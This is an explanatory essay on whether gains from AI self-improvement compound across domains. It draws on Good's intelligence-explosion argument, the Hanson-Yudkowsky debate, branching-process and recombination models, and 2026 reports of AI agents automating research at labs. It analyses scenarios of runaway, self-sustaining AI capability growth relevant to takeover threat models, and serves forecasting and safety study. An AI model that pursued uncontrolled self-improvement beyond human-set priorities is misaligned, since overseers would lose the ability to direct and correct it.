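# Whether Gains from AI Self-Improvement Compound Reliably Across Problem Domains

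## What it means for self-improvement to compound

In a self-improvement loop, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which then help with the next round. As of 2026, AI systems write most of the code and run many of the experiments at some AI companies. Researchers disagree about whether the gains from this loop compound, meaning that each gain makes later gains larger or faster. They also disagree about how far any compounding would spread beyond the few kinds of problems where AI improves fastest.

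The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

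Good's premises show only that such a machine could design one better successor. An explosion also requires the successor to be able to repeat the step, which Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* identifies as an implicit assumption in Good's reasoning. The gains must not shrink, either. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, with each gain half as large as the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good said, but none ever reaches 120.

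For the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the open problem is whether reinvesting improvements in thinking ability brings sustained returns (*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, 2013). The philosopher David Chalmers had already named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

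One argument against the thesis, which Yudkowsky describes without endorsing, is that many computing tasks require exponentially more effort for each equal gain in performance. If 1,000 units of effort yield 3 units of improvement on such a task (the base-10 logarithm of 1,000), adding those 3 units to the effort and starting again yields about 3.001, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. On the other side, Yudkowsky cites human evolution, where large gains in thinking ability apparently did not take exponentially more natural selection, though he calls this version of the argument heavily simplified. Economists have since also questioned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some other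 input limits the loop.

Good's definition also assumes breadth. The machine it describes surpasses people at all intellectual activities, so the question of whether a gain in one kind of problem carries over to others doesn't arise. That question matters a great deal for the AI systems of 2026, because their abilities are uneven.

### The loop in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It also describes a small experiment that the company repeats with every new model. Each model gets a program that trains a small AI system and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in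 May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview roughly a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they can't be used to predict savings on a real training run. The comparison between models is more informative, but it covers only one part of research, which is finding a better way to reach a goal that someone else has set.

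OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar pattern at a competitor. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was running AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. They also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

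Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on AI that takes part in its own improvement, from systems that revise their own answers to systems that train on data they generate or conduct AI research. They rightly object that the field's vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") conflates very different ambitions. A model can improve a draft, for example, without becoming more capable itself.

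### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

The term "recursive self-improvement", or RSI, has the same trouble. In a research note, METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, distinguishes three uses:

- Any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. METR finds this use in Elon Musk and Andrej Karpathy, among others.
- Full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. This is Anthropic's definition, and Anthropic adds that nobody has got there yet.
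- Feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, so that the percentage rate of growth itself keeps rising. METR attributes this use to Nathan Lambert.

The first of these describes AI development in 2026. Either of the other two could happen without the other. A lab could automate all of its research and still improve more slowly every year because the remaining ideas were harder to find. Progress could also accelerate while people still chose every research question, if AI multiplied how much each of them got done. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic distinguishing two senses of the term, a "maximalist" one in which an AI designs its own successor and a "prosaic" one in which AI labs see a compounding speed-up in productivity.

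Other definitions only partly overlap with these. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, says that Yudkowsky used the term in 2008 to mean an AI that rewrites the code it is running on, which is narrower than automated research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* includes a "compounding feedback loop" in its definition, so self-improvement in that sense compounds by definition, regardless of what anyone measures.

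Cunningham and colleagues avoid RSI as a technical term and ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, which is progress that keeps speeding up without added people or computing power from outside. This is the most useful definition here because it replaces a dispute over words with a question that measurements could settle.

### Returns, elasticity and transfer

Suppose a lab uses an AI system to find ways to make training AI models cheaper. In January the system finds ten improvements of about equal worth, and the lab uses them to train a new system that is 20 per cent more capable. If the new system finds twelve such improvements in February, January's gain has enlarged February's, and the gains compound. If it finds ten again, the lab is still making progress, but no faster than before. If it finds only seven because the easy improvements are gone, diminishing returns have outweighed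 the system's added capability.

Economists measure the strength of such a link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the other inputs stay fixed. If we ignore for now that ideas get harder to find, the elasticity is 1 when 20 per cent more capability brings 20 per cent more improvements, and about a half when it brings only 10 per cent more. The elasticities along a chain multiply, so a loop can be weak even when every link in it works. For example, if a 1 per cent gain in the efficiency of the lab's algorithms raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and capability passes on half of its percentage gain to the discovery of new algorithms, discovery rises by only 0.25 per cent, a quarter of the original gain.

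So far the lab has worked in one domain, a class of problems that require similar knowledge and methods. Suppose it also tests its systems on chip design and persuasion. The new system's score rises from 50 to 54 in chip design and stays at 50 in persuasion. Transfer is the effect of a gain in one domain on performance in another. Here there is some transfer from training software to chip design and none to persuasion. If the persuasion score had dropped, transfer to persuasion would have been negative.

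### Growth over five rounds

Three systems start at 100 points. The first gains 10 points each round, and the second gains 10 per cent. The third also starts by gaining 10 per cent, but its rate rises by five percentage points each round until it reaches 30 per cent.

| Round | Adds 10 points | Adds 10 per cent | Adds 10, 15, 20, 25, then 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
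| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 126.5 |
| 3 | 130 | 133.1 | 151.8 |
| 4 | 140 | 146.4 | 189.8 |
| 5 | 150 | 161.1 | 246.7 |

The three systems are indistinguishable after one round, and after two rounds constant addition and constant percentage growth differ by only one point. By round 20, the totals are 300, about 673 and more than 600,000. A short record is therefore poor evidence of which pattern a process follows, and the AI research loop has only a short record.

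Constant addition does not compound, because no gain makes the next one larger. As a share of the total, the gains fall from 10 per cent to about 7. Constant percentage growth does compound, but Cunningham and colleagues call it a knife-edge because the growth rate falls over time if the feedback is slightly weaker and rises if it is slightly stronger. The last column shows a rising growth rate, which counts as self-sustaining acceleration if nobody adds people or computing power.

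Growth can be faster than constant addition but slower than constant percentage growth. Gains of 10, 10.5, 11 and 11.5 points compound because they get larger, but each is a smaller percentage of the total than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues describe this kind of growth as "fizzling out", even though the total may keep rising without limit. Evidence that gains compound therefore supports a much weaker claim than Good's. Even the growth in the last column is not an intelligence explosion in these economists' strict sense, which requires capability to reach infinity in finite time. Its total is finite after any finite number of rounds, so it could meet that definition only if the rounds also kept getting shorter.

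Real data bring two further difficulties. First, the choice of scale can change the pattern. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every year, it grows by a constant percentage when measured in hours, but by a constant amount when measured in doublings. Second, inputs from outside the loop can also speed up growth. According to Anthropic, the length of task that AI models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven, which looks like the accelerating column. But OpenAI, for example, says its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, and we can't tell from the faster trend alone how much of the speedup came from the loop and how much from the extra machines.

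### Whether, how steadily and where

The question of whether AI self-improvement compounds reliably may refer to any of three things. The first is whether gains compound at all, which the growth patterns bear on. The second is whether gains are predictable. Starting from 100, five rounds of 10 per cent growth end at 161, and so do four rounds of no growth followed by a jump of 61 per cent. An observer in the fourth round of the second case would reasonably have concluded that the loop had failed. Growth by a constant amount is perfectly predictable but does not compound. How uneven AI progress is likely to be depends partly on where it comes from. Anthropic argues that most of it is incremental and that new paradigms, such as the Transformer design behind current language models, arrive years apart. If so, automating the incremental work might give fairly steady gains between paradigms, but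 it would do little to help forecasters predict when the next paradigm will arrive.

Gains in AI research may not extend to other domains. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which is skill at improving AI algorithms, from broad capability at the wide range of work that people value, and they allow that narrow capability could accelerate alone. There are already some signs of unevenness. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured capabilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. He also believes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more focus, but it gives priority to automating AI research. Which domains benefit therefore depends partly on where a company directs its effort. Anthropic expects the skills of a fully automated AI researcher to transfer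 to the rest of science, though such systems do not yet exist. It adds that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use until those decades have passed.

Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from an online debate in late 2008 between Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the risks of AI, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) records their argument over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "go foom". Hanson thought that sets of tools which help to improve one another sometimes advance in a burst, but that such bursts usually run out quickly. In the post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky distinguished cascades, in which one improvement leads to different ones, from cycles, in which a repeatable process uses its own output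 as input. He counted cycles as an especially regular kind of cascade, and conceded that AI self-improvement would not be perfectly smooth, since nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code repeatedly.

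## Cascades: one improvement makes others more likely

Yudkowsky's first example of a cascade is the evolution of the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their genetic material, and their lines separated only a few million years ago, yet human brains have many improvements that chimpanzee brains lack. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* offers a guess at how one led to the next. Modelling the minds of others led to better self-modelling, which supported recursion (the ability to embed one thought in another), which made language possible. Language gave rise to politics, politics rewarded outwitting rivals, and in time people began to choose mates for their wit. Yudkowsky doesn't insist on this order, because the fossil record can't settle it. He argues that one improvement led to another in the human line, a sequence that never started in chimpanzees.

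Natural selection kept working at the same rate, but each improvement made another more likely. A cascade can therefore look like a sudden jump in the historical record even when the effort behind it is constant. Similarly, a burst of progress in AI may mean that AI systems have made research faster, or only that researchers working at their usual pace have found a series of connected improvements.

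Farming is the other main example. Farmers stayed in one place and repeated the same work, which led to regular trade, then records of debt, then writing. Farm surpluses also supported cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. Yudkowsky thinks writing and specialisation did more for the growth of knowledge than the larger population did, since a hundred times as many people without writing probably didn't accumulate ideas a hundred times as fast.

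Replying under the post, Hanson found it historically implausible that writing was the main cause of the faster growth that came with farming. He thought specialisation was a more promising explanation, but doubted that too. Another commenter pointed out that nomads, who were few and unspecialised, seem to have contributed iron, riding and stirrups. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because Hanson was considering economic growth and Yudkowsky the accumulation of knowledge. But the dispute also shows how hard it is to work out what each link in a cascade contributed, even in hindsight.

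Cascades are even harder to forecast. Yudkowsky writes that predicting what will cascade "seems like a very difficult sort of problem", and he concedes that human intelligence is a sample of one. Both of his examples are also successful cascades. Nobody has a list of the inventions that might have led to others but didn't, so we can't use his examples to estimate how often an improvement starts a cascade.

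### Insights

An insight, in Yudkowsky's sense, is a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. Calculus is the standard example. Newton needed it for his work on gravity, but it applies to any problem about continuous change. In a cascade, by contrast, one particular solution leads to another, as debt records led to writing.

Evolution has occasionally produced something similar. The ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make a far wider range of proteins than cells were using when it evolved, so it made many later adaptations easier to evolve.

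More often, evolution produces special cases. In a parable by Yudkowsky, creatures evolve the ability to add 5 to things because it solves some of their problems. Later they evolve a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually their special cases cover almost everything they meet, so general addition would no longer bring any reproductive advantage, and they never evolve it. Similarly, an AI system that improved through many narrow fixes could do well on the problems its developers tested and gain nothing on unfamiliar ones.

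Insights cascade more easily than evolutionary adaptations because people can examine a good idea and deliberately look for others near it, which natural selection can't do. But *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* denies that insights form cycles. Repeating the steps by which Newton arrived at calculus would produce calculus again, not increasingly powerful versions of it. By contrast, the first nuclear reactor ran in a cycle, because neutrons from split atoms went on to split more atoms. Yudkowsky still expected insight to matter for self-improvement, and he expected AI systems to make a sudden jump once they could do AI theory themselves.

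### A cascade as a branching process

Yudkowsky gave no equations for cascades, but he suggested asking how many further improvements each self-improvement sets off on average. This average is the multiplication factor, k. Mathematicians study such chains as branching processes, in which each member of one generation independently produces a random number of members of the next. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

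Suppose each improvement is relevant to five related problems and makes each one solvable with probability p. Every problem that becomes solvable is then solved, and its solution is a new improvement relevant to five more problems. Each improvement then leads directly to 5p new ones on average, so the multiplication factor is 5p.

With p = 0.18, k is 0.9. One improvement leads on average to 0.9 more in the first round, 0.81 in the second and 0.729 in the third. Including the first improvement, the average total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Few chains are close to that average. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.82⁵) that the first improvement opens none of its five problems, and just over half of all chains stop after one or two improvements. A small number of very long chains bring the average up to 10.

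A cascade with k below 1 can still be valuable because it multiplies outside work. If k is 0.9 and researchers supply ten new improvements a month, the total eventually settles at about 100 a month. The cascade dies out if the researchers stop.

With p = 0.22, k is 1.1, and the average number of new improvements grows by 10 per cent every round without limit. Even so, most chains that start from a single improvement die out. Let q be the probability that such a chain eventually stops. It stops only if all five problems come to nothing. A problem comes to nothing if the improvement fails to open it, which has probability 0.78. It also comes to nothing if the improvement does open it, with probability 0.22, but the new chain that starts there later stops. The new chain is in the same position as the original one, so it too stops with probability q. Each problem therefore comes to nothing with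 probability 0.78 + 0.22q, and for all five together:

q = (0.78 + 0.22q)⁵

Setting q to 1 always solves this equation, but when k is above 1 the correct solution is a smaller one. We can find it by following the chain round by round. The chance that the chain stops in the first round is 0.78⁵, or about 0.29. Substituting 0.29 for q on the right-hand side gives 0.43, the chance that it has stopped by the second round, and repeating the step gives 0.51 for the third. The results level off at about 0.783, so about 78 per cent of chains die out even though the average chain grows.

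More starting points make it less likely that every cascade dies out. With ten independent starts, the chance of that is 0.783¹⁰, or about 9 per cent. On average, only about two of the ten survive, and all the later growth comes from those two. If each start were in a different domain, most domains would see a few improvements and then nothing, and nobody could predict which domains would keep improving.

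The table compares this with a process that grows by exactly 10 per cent every round. Both start from one improvement. The figures are new improvements per round, except for the share of cascades that have died out.

| Round | Exactly 10 per cent growth | Average over all cascades | Cascades that have died out | Average over surviving cascades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 29% | 1.5 |
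| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 43% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 60% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 70% | 8.7 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 76% | 28.0 |

The averages are identical, but a forecaster who relied on them would be wrong about almost every cascade. Someone who studied only the survivors would also overestimate k, because by round five the surviving cascades have grown by about 32 per cent a round, roughly three times the true rate. This is a good reason not to infer too much from human evolution or farming, both of which survived.

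Chains that die out at p = 0.22 produce between 10 and 11 improvements on average, almost the same as the 10 at p = 0.18. Seeing one chain of AI improvements end would therefore also be weak evidence about whether k was above or below 1.

### When the odds change

The model keeps p fixed, which is unrealistic, partly because researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. Suppose p starts at 0.22 and loses 2 per cent of its value every round. After five rounds k has fallen below 1. The average number of new improvements per round peaks at about 1.3 times its starting level, and every chain eventually dies out.

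There is some evidence from computer science that the surge of new ideas after an AI breakthrough fades. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*. They counted each noun as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without such use. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and again after the Transformer in 2017, but declined each time afterwards. Each breakthrough also raised the number of ideas the field could sustain, but the number in use then fell below that level, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. The number in use already seems to be falling in the period of large language models, though the researchers consider that record too short for a definite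 conclusion.

Lu and colleagues attribute the decline in new nouns to crowding. About 54 per cent of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI, and they argue that such concentration uses up the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough would come from. If they are right, p depends on how researchers divide their attention as well as on how many easy problems remain. Thousands of copies of one AI model might make the crowding worse if they all pursued similar leads. However, new nouns are a crude measure of progress. AI systems became far more capable in the years after the Transformer, so a decline in new nouns evidently doesn't prevent rapid gains in performance.

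The odds may also rise, because a more capable AI system can solve problems that the previous one could not. If p starts at 0.18 and grows by 2 per cent of its value each round, k exceeds 1 after six rounds. By then, about 79 per cent of chains that began with one improvement have stopped. Rising ability would therefore help most in domains where many chains run at once or people keep starting new ones.

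Finally, p is probably lower between distant domains. Suppose that three of the five problems are in the same domain as the improvement and open with probability 0.35, while the other two are in other domains and open with probability 0.05. Within the domain, k is 1.05, so a cascade can sustain itself there, but it takes ten improvements on average to produce one in another domain.

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) examined words in texts, songs in online music catalogues, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags on online content. It counted any first occurrence as a novelty, such as the first time a listener played a particular artist. Events on related subjects came closer together in time than they did when the researchers shuffled the records at random. This fits the idea that one novelty leads to related ones, but it is weak evidence about how far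 improvements in AI would spread, because playing a new song is much easier than making a discovery.

Their mathematical model is more useful here. It formalises what the theorist Stuart Kauffman called the "adjacent possible", everything that is one step away from what already exists. In the model, someone draws coloured balls from an urn and puts each one back with extra copies of the same colour. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add several balls in entirely new colours, so each novelty creates further possibilities. But novelties still become rarer if enough extra copies are added each time. In one such case, the number of different colours drawn grows with the square root of the number of draws, so 100 times as many draws yield only ten times as many colours. The rate of novelties also declined in all four sets of records. A growing supply of possibilities is therefore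 not enough to make discovery compound.

### Recombining existing ideas

In the branching model, the prospects of a new improvement don't depend on how many others exist. Many inventions combine earlier ones, however, so a larger stock gives researchers more to work with. The equation in *The TAP equation* (2022), named after the theory of the adjacent possible, expresses this as follows:

next stock = (1 − μ) × present stock + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + …

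Here μ is the share of existing objects lost in each step, and each α is the fraction of combinations of a given size that produce something new. Going from ten objects to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190, and the number of combinations of two or more from 1,013 to more than a million. Growth in this model can be much faster than exponential.

Whether such growth lasts depends on how long old inventions stay useful. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) presents a model that, in its simplest version, lets any two inventions combine. Doubling the stock of inventions therefore quadruples the rate of invention, and the stock becomes infinite at a finite date. Fitted to United States patents filed from 1980 to 2010, the model puts that date at 2027. The date reflects the model's assumptions more than it predicts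 what will happen in 2027, and Solé, Amor and Valverde note that deciding which years to include is far from simple. Over the longer record, patents grew roughly exponentially during the industrial revolution, then more slowly before they accelerated.

Solé and colleagues therefore added ageing. If old inventions gradually become less useful but never drop out entirely, runaway growth is still possible, provided each new invention combines more than 1/(1 − γ) earlier ones, where γ measures how fast inventions age. At γ = 0.5, for example, that means more than two. If inventions instead become obsolete after a fixed number of newer ones have appeared, only a recent group of roughly constant size can still combine. Growth then also looks explosive at first, but slows until it is linear. For AI, much may depend on whether an improvement remains usable when developers change the design of their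 models.

*The Interacting Branching Process as a Simple Model of Innovation* (Sood, Mathieu and colleagues, 2010) describes a model in which each new invention pairs with every existing one, and each pair yields a random number of further inventions. The multiplication factor k, the average number of further inventions each new one leads to, therefore rises as the stock of inventions grows. If a pair yields 1/10,000 of an invention on average, k reaches 1 when there are 10,000 inventions.

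This removes the sharp threshold at k = 1 that separates growth from certain extinction in ordinary branching. A process that starts from one invention has some chance of lasting forever at any yield above zero. When the yield is low, that chance is tiny, and halving the yield roughly squares the chance. The few processes that survive add about one invention per generation for a long time and then grow faster than exponentially. Rapid obsolescence can hold a process at a low level that it escapes only through a rare run of luck. Sood and colleagues checked these results against computer simulations. Their comparison with the Dark Ages before the Renaissance is only suggestive. In the model, a long period of slow progress can precede an explosion, but an observer would also see slow progress in most processes that are about to fail.

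All of these models make combinations abundant, but somebody has to find the useful ones. When Yudkowsky wrote in his post that economists don't ask where discoveries come from, one commenter recommended *Recombinant Growth* (1998), in which growth is ultimately limited less by generating new ideas than by processing potential ideas into usable form. If an AI system proposes a million changes to a training method, someone or some other system must test them to find the improvements, so the cascade can move no faster than the tests.

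### Searching for the next step

Researchers also have to find a route from one useful technology to the next. Some economists have modelled this search with percolation theory, which studies how fluid passes through a porous material. The fluid gets through only if enough open pores connect, and near a critical share of open pores, a small change in that share can decide whether it does. In the economists' models, the pores are technologies, and researchers look for workable ones close to the best they already have.

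*A percolation model of innovation in complex technology spaces* (2005) used simulations to vary how far researchers could search. With a wider search, they were less likely to get stuck, and the average rate of innovation rose until it reached a plateau. But in environments with many workable technologies, a medium range did worse than a short or long one because researchers duplicated one another's work. Most innovations were small and a few were very large. An AI system with knowledge of many fields might search more widely than a human specialist and so get stuck less often, but its progress could still come in very unequal steps.

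Innovation also depends on how researchers behave. *Self-organization of R&D search in complex technology spaces* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2005) extended the model by adding firms whose research budgets grew when they succeeded. Some firms stayed in one region of the space, while others tended to move towards whichever nearby region had recently progressed most. When firms moved, the sizes of innovations became far more unequal. Moving did not always raise the overall rate of innovation, but it did when technologies were easier on average or varied more in difficulty. AI companies behave somewhat like the moving firms when they shift researchers and computing power towards whatever has just worked.

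Connections between technologies can speed up progress but also make it less stable. *A ‘Speed Limit’ for Innovation* (2025), from the research institute Complexity Science Hub, describes a model by two of its researchers, Edward Lee and Ernesto Ortega-Díaz. In the model, firms advance into new possibilities while obsolescence removes old ones behind them. The possibilities may form a tree, in which only one path leads to each innovation, or a structure more like a scaffold, in which many paths do. Extra connections made discovery faster, but they also narrowed the range of conditions between runaway growth and collapse. The model is abstract, and it is unclear how closely real technologies are connected. If AI research is more like the scaffold, an advance that links machine learning more tightly to drug discovery or robotics could speed up progress in the linked fields and make it less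 stable.

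## Cycles: putting the output back in

In a cycle, the same step repeats because the output of each round becomes the input of the next. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky describes this as connecting "the output pipe to the input pipe". Farming led to writing, but this was not a cycle because writing did not lead back to farming. Cycles are much easier to forecast than other cascades because they are more regular, but they aren't necessarily gradual, as his main example shows.

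### The Chicago reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a layered pile of graphite and uranium, in a squash court at the University of Chicago. In a reactor, the multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons from one split uranium atom that go on to split another. What happens to each neutron is a matter of chance, as it was for each improvement in the branching model, but a reactor contains so many neutrons that its overall behavior follows the average.

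Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. Once layer 57 was in place, the team withdrew the last neutron-absorbing control rod in steps. After each step, the radiation rose and then levelled off. While k was below 1, the pile could only multiply the few neutrons that uranium emits on its own, just as a dying cascade only multiplies the work of outside researchers. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another 12 inches, and the radiation kept climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

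The k of that reaction was 1.0006. Each round of splitting increased the number of neutrons by only 0.06 per cent, so doubling took about 1,155 rounds. Those rounds took two minutes, an average of about a tenth of a second each. If k had been 0.9994, only about 0.12 per cent lower, a burst of neutrons would have halved every two minutes and died away.

If AI self-improvement were a cycle close to its threshold, a modest improvement in research tools could have a similarly abrupt effect. Yudkowsky left that analogy "as an exercise for the reader", and one commenter complained that the story established nothing Hanson would have disputed. Fermi also understood the mechanism well enough to calculate the threshold before he reached it, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how one AI improvement leads to the next.

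### One bond or many

Output has to be put back in more than once for gains to keep compounding. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend is persuaded to buy a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but he spends the $500 too. After t years he has earned $100,500 × t instead of $100,000 × t, so he is permanently better off, but his income stopped rising after the first increase.

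Suppose he instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5 per cent interest and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest. His holdings then grow by 0.8 × 5 = 4 per cent a year:

holdings after t years = $100,000 × 1.04ᵗ

They double in about 18 years. After 30 years they are worth about $324,000 and pay roughly $16,200 a year in interest, compared with $5,000 at the start. If he had spent all the interest, he would still be getting $5,000 a year.

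Yudkowsky puts the self-optimising compiler in the same class as the single bond. A compiler translates code into a form that computers can run, and a good one can produce a faster version of itself. But the faster version finds the same improvements as the old one, so the speed-up happens only once.

### The windfall test

Yudkowsky suggests testing whether a process uses its own output to grow by adding some output from outside and seeing whether the growth rate changes. Suppose a saver unexpectedly receives $10,000. If she buys $100 of bonds every year regardless, the windfall will not change her later income. If she invests half of any money she receives, she will buy another $5,000 of bonds and earn an extra $250 a year at 5 per cent.

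A saver who invests only a thousandth of the windfall also passes the test, but gains just 50 cents a year. Yudkowsky calls this a sustained but extremely weak loop, and any stronger loop would soon overtake it. The size of the response is therefore what matters. In the 4 per cent example, a windfall increases the dollars gained each year but does not change the percentage rate.

Yudkowsky then applied the test to Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing power doubles every 18 months. Some people argued that this was already a self-improvement loop, because chip engineers use computers. He imagined Intel's engineers first with only computers from 1998, and then with sealed computers from 2018. In a strong loop, ten extra years of computing power would make progress many times faster. He guessed that the doubling time would change by only about a month in either direction.

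His readers challenged the guess. One pointed out that engineers must simulate a complex chip before they make it, and that 1998 machines could not handle the simulation. Yudkowsky answered that clusters of old machines would be enough. A former Intel engineer thought that computers from ten years ahead might make design cycles hundreds of times faster, but conservatively assumed no speed-up in manufacturing methods, which need a lot of physical experimentation. On that account, the number of transistors on a chip depends on manufacturing, the slower part of the work.

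Next, Yudkowsky supposed that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. They need 18 months of their own thinking time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine, the third takes four and a half, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total never passes 36 months. If y is the thinking time that has gone by and computing speed grows as eʸ, then:

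dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

This reaches infinity at date C. Yudkowsky notes that known physics rules out infinite computation in finite time, so the equation must fail before then. But in his windfall test, chips from six doublings in the future would multiply the calendar rate of growth by 2⁶, or 64, even if the engineers knew nothing new.

Faster thinking also shortens setbacks. If a stall in chip technology would last ten years with ordinary engineers, engineers who think 64 times as fast would get through it in about eight weeks. But they would still need ten years' worth of thought, and if no further improvement were possible, they would be stuck at any speed. If the pace depends on physical experiments, the calculation has to use the speed of the laboratory equipment instead of the speed of thought.

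Yudkowsky calls the scenario unrealistic and thinks it avoids the more interesting case of minds that get smarter as well as faster. AI research in 2026 lies somewhere between his two groups of engineers. AI agents run on chips, so faster chips speed them up directly, but the people who set their goals don't think any faster.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was using "recursive" in two ways. One meaning is a loop of factors that each encourage the next. Hanson wrote that such loops exist but need not accelerate. The other meaning is accelerating growth, and he wrote that nobody had shown that any particular scenario, including engineers running on their own chips, would produce it.

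Better roads and richer farms, for example, can reinforce each other without producing lasting growth. If each 1 per cent rise in farm income leads to road improvements that raise income by only another 0.25 per cent, a good harvest that initially raises income by 1 per cent will raise it by about 1.33 per cent in total, and then growth will stop.

Yudkowsky replied that he meant neither definition. To "add a recursion", in his sense, is to take a process whose output depends on elapsed time and make its rate of growth depend on its own output instead. The result need not accelerate, and he expected that for most AI systems it would not. Yudkowsky had also said that Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse, was not recursive "enough", and Hanson asked how that was possible if recursion was a feature of an equation. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's inventions sped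 up his engineering too little to bring many further inventions. That is a claim about an elasticity, which measures the strength of a link, and the debate would have been clearer if it had been about elasticities from the start.

Hanson's other complaint was that the model was "extremely stark" and left out what even the simplest growth models contain. In a textbook model, capital wears out, and each extra machine adds less output than the last if the number of workers stays the same. Suppose output is the square root of the capital stock, people reinvest 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out every year. One unit of capital yields one unit of output, so capital grows by 15 per cent in the first year. At four units it grows by 5 per cent. At 16 units, output is 4 and people reinvest 0.8, which only replaces the 0.8 that wears out, so growth stops even though reinvestment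 continues. A windfall of four units would raise output for a while, but the stock would then shrink back towards 16.

The bond example avoids all this because its return is fixed at 5 per cent. A fixed return is a reasonable assumption for one small saver in a large economy, but a much stronger one for an AI industry that accounts for a noticeable share of all investment.

### What makes capital reinvestable

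Yudkowsky also gives a simple example of an economic cycle. Someone uses a potato and an hour of labour to make a potato clock, then sells it for two potatoes. A maker who starts with one potato and reinvests everything has 1,024 potatoes after ten rounds, but the next round takes 1,024 hours of labour. Working alone for eight hours a day, the maker can gain only eight potatoes a day, so growth becomes linear instead of exponential. To keep doubling, the maker has to be able to pay other workers in potatoes.

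Capital avoids this problem because it has four properties. Its units are interchangeable, whatever their source. It can be stored until there is something worth buying. Sellers of almost any input accept it. And when invested well, it produces more capital. An output with all four properties is a universal resource, a term Yudkowsky does not use. The AI industry has several candidates: money, computing power, copies of AI workers and general intelligence, which is the hardest to judge.

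Money comes closest, but it can't buy what hasn't been made yet. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), Anthropic expects to pay $125–150 billion for additional chip capacity that suppliers will deliver only between 2028 and 2031. Spending also brings in more money only if there are enough customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that buys computing power expecting tenfold annual growth and gets only fivefold growth would go bankrupt. An AI company that doubles its data centres may have to cut its prices to fill them, so it can't count on doubling its income as a bondholder who doubles an investment normally can.

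Computing power is harder to store. A chip lasts for years, but any hour it sits idle is lost, and Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity it has reserved whether or not it uses it. Chips of different designs are only partly interchangeable, since developers have to adapt their software to each. Owners can rent out their machines and use the proceeds to buy most other inputs. But computing power can't produce more computing power without factories, materials and electricity. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI could keep improving on a fixed stock of hardware, through better software alone. Developers would then not need new chips, but they would still need to run experiments on the ones they have.

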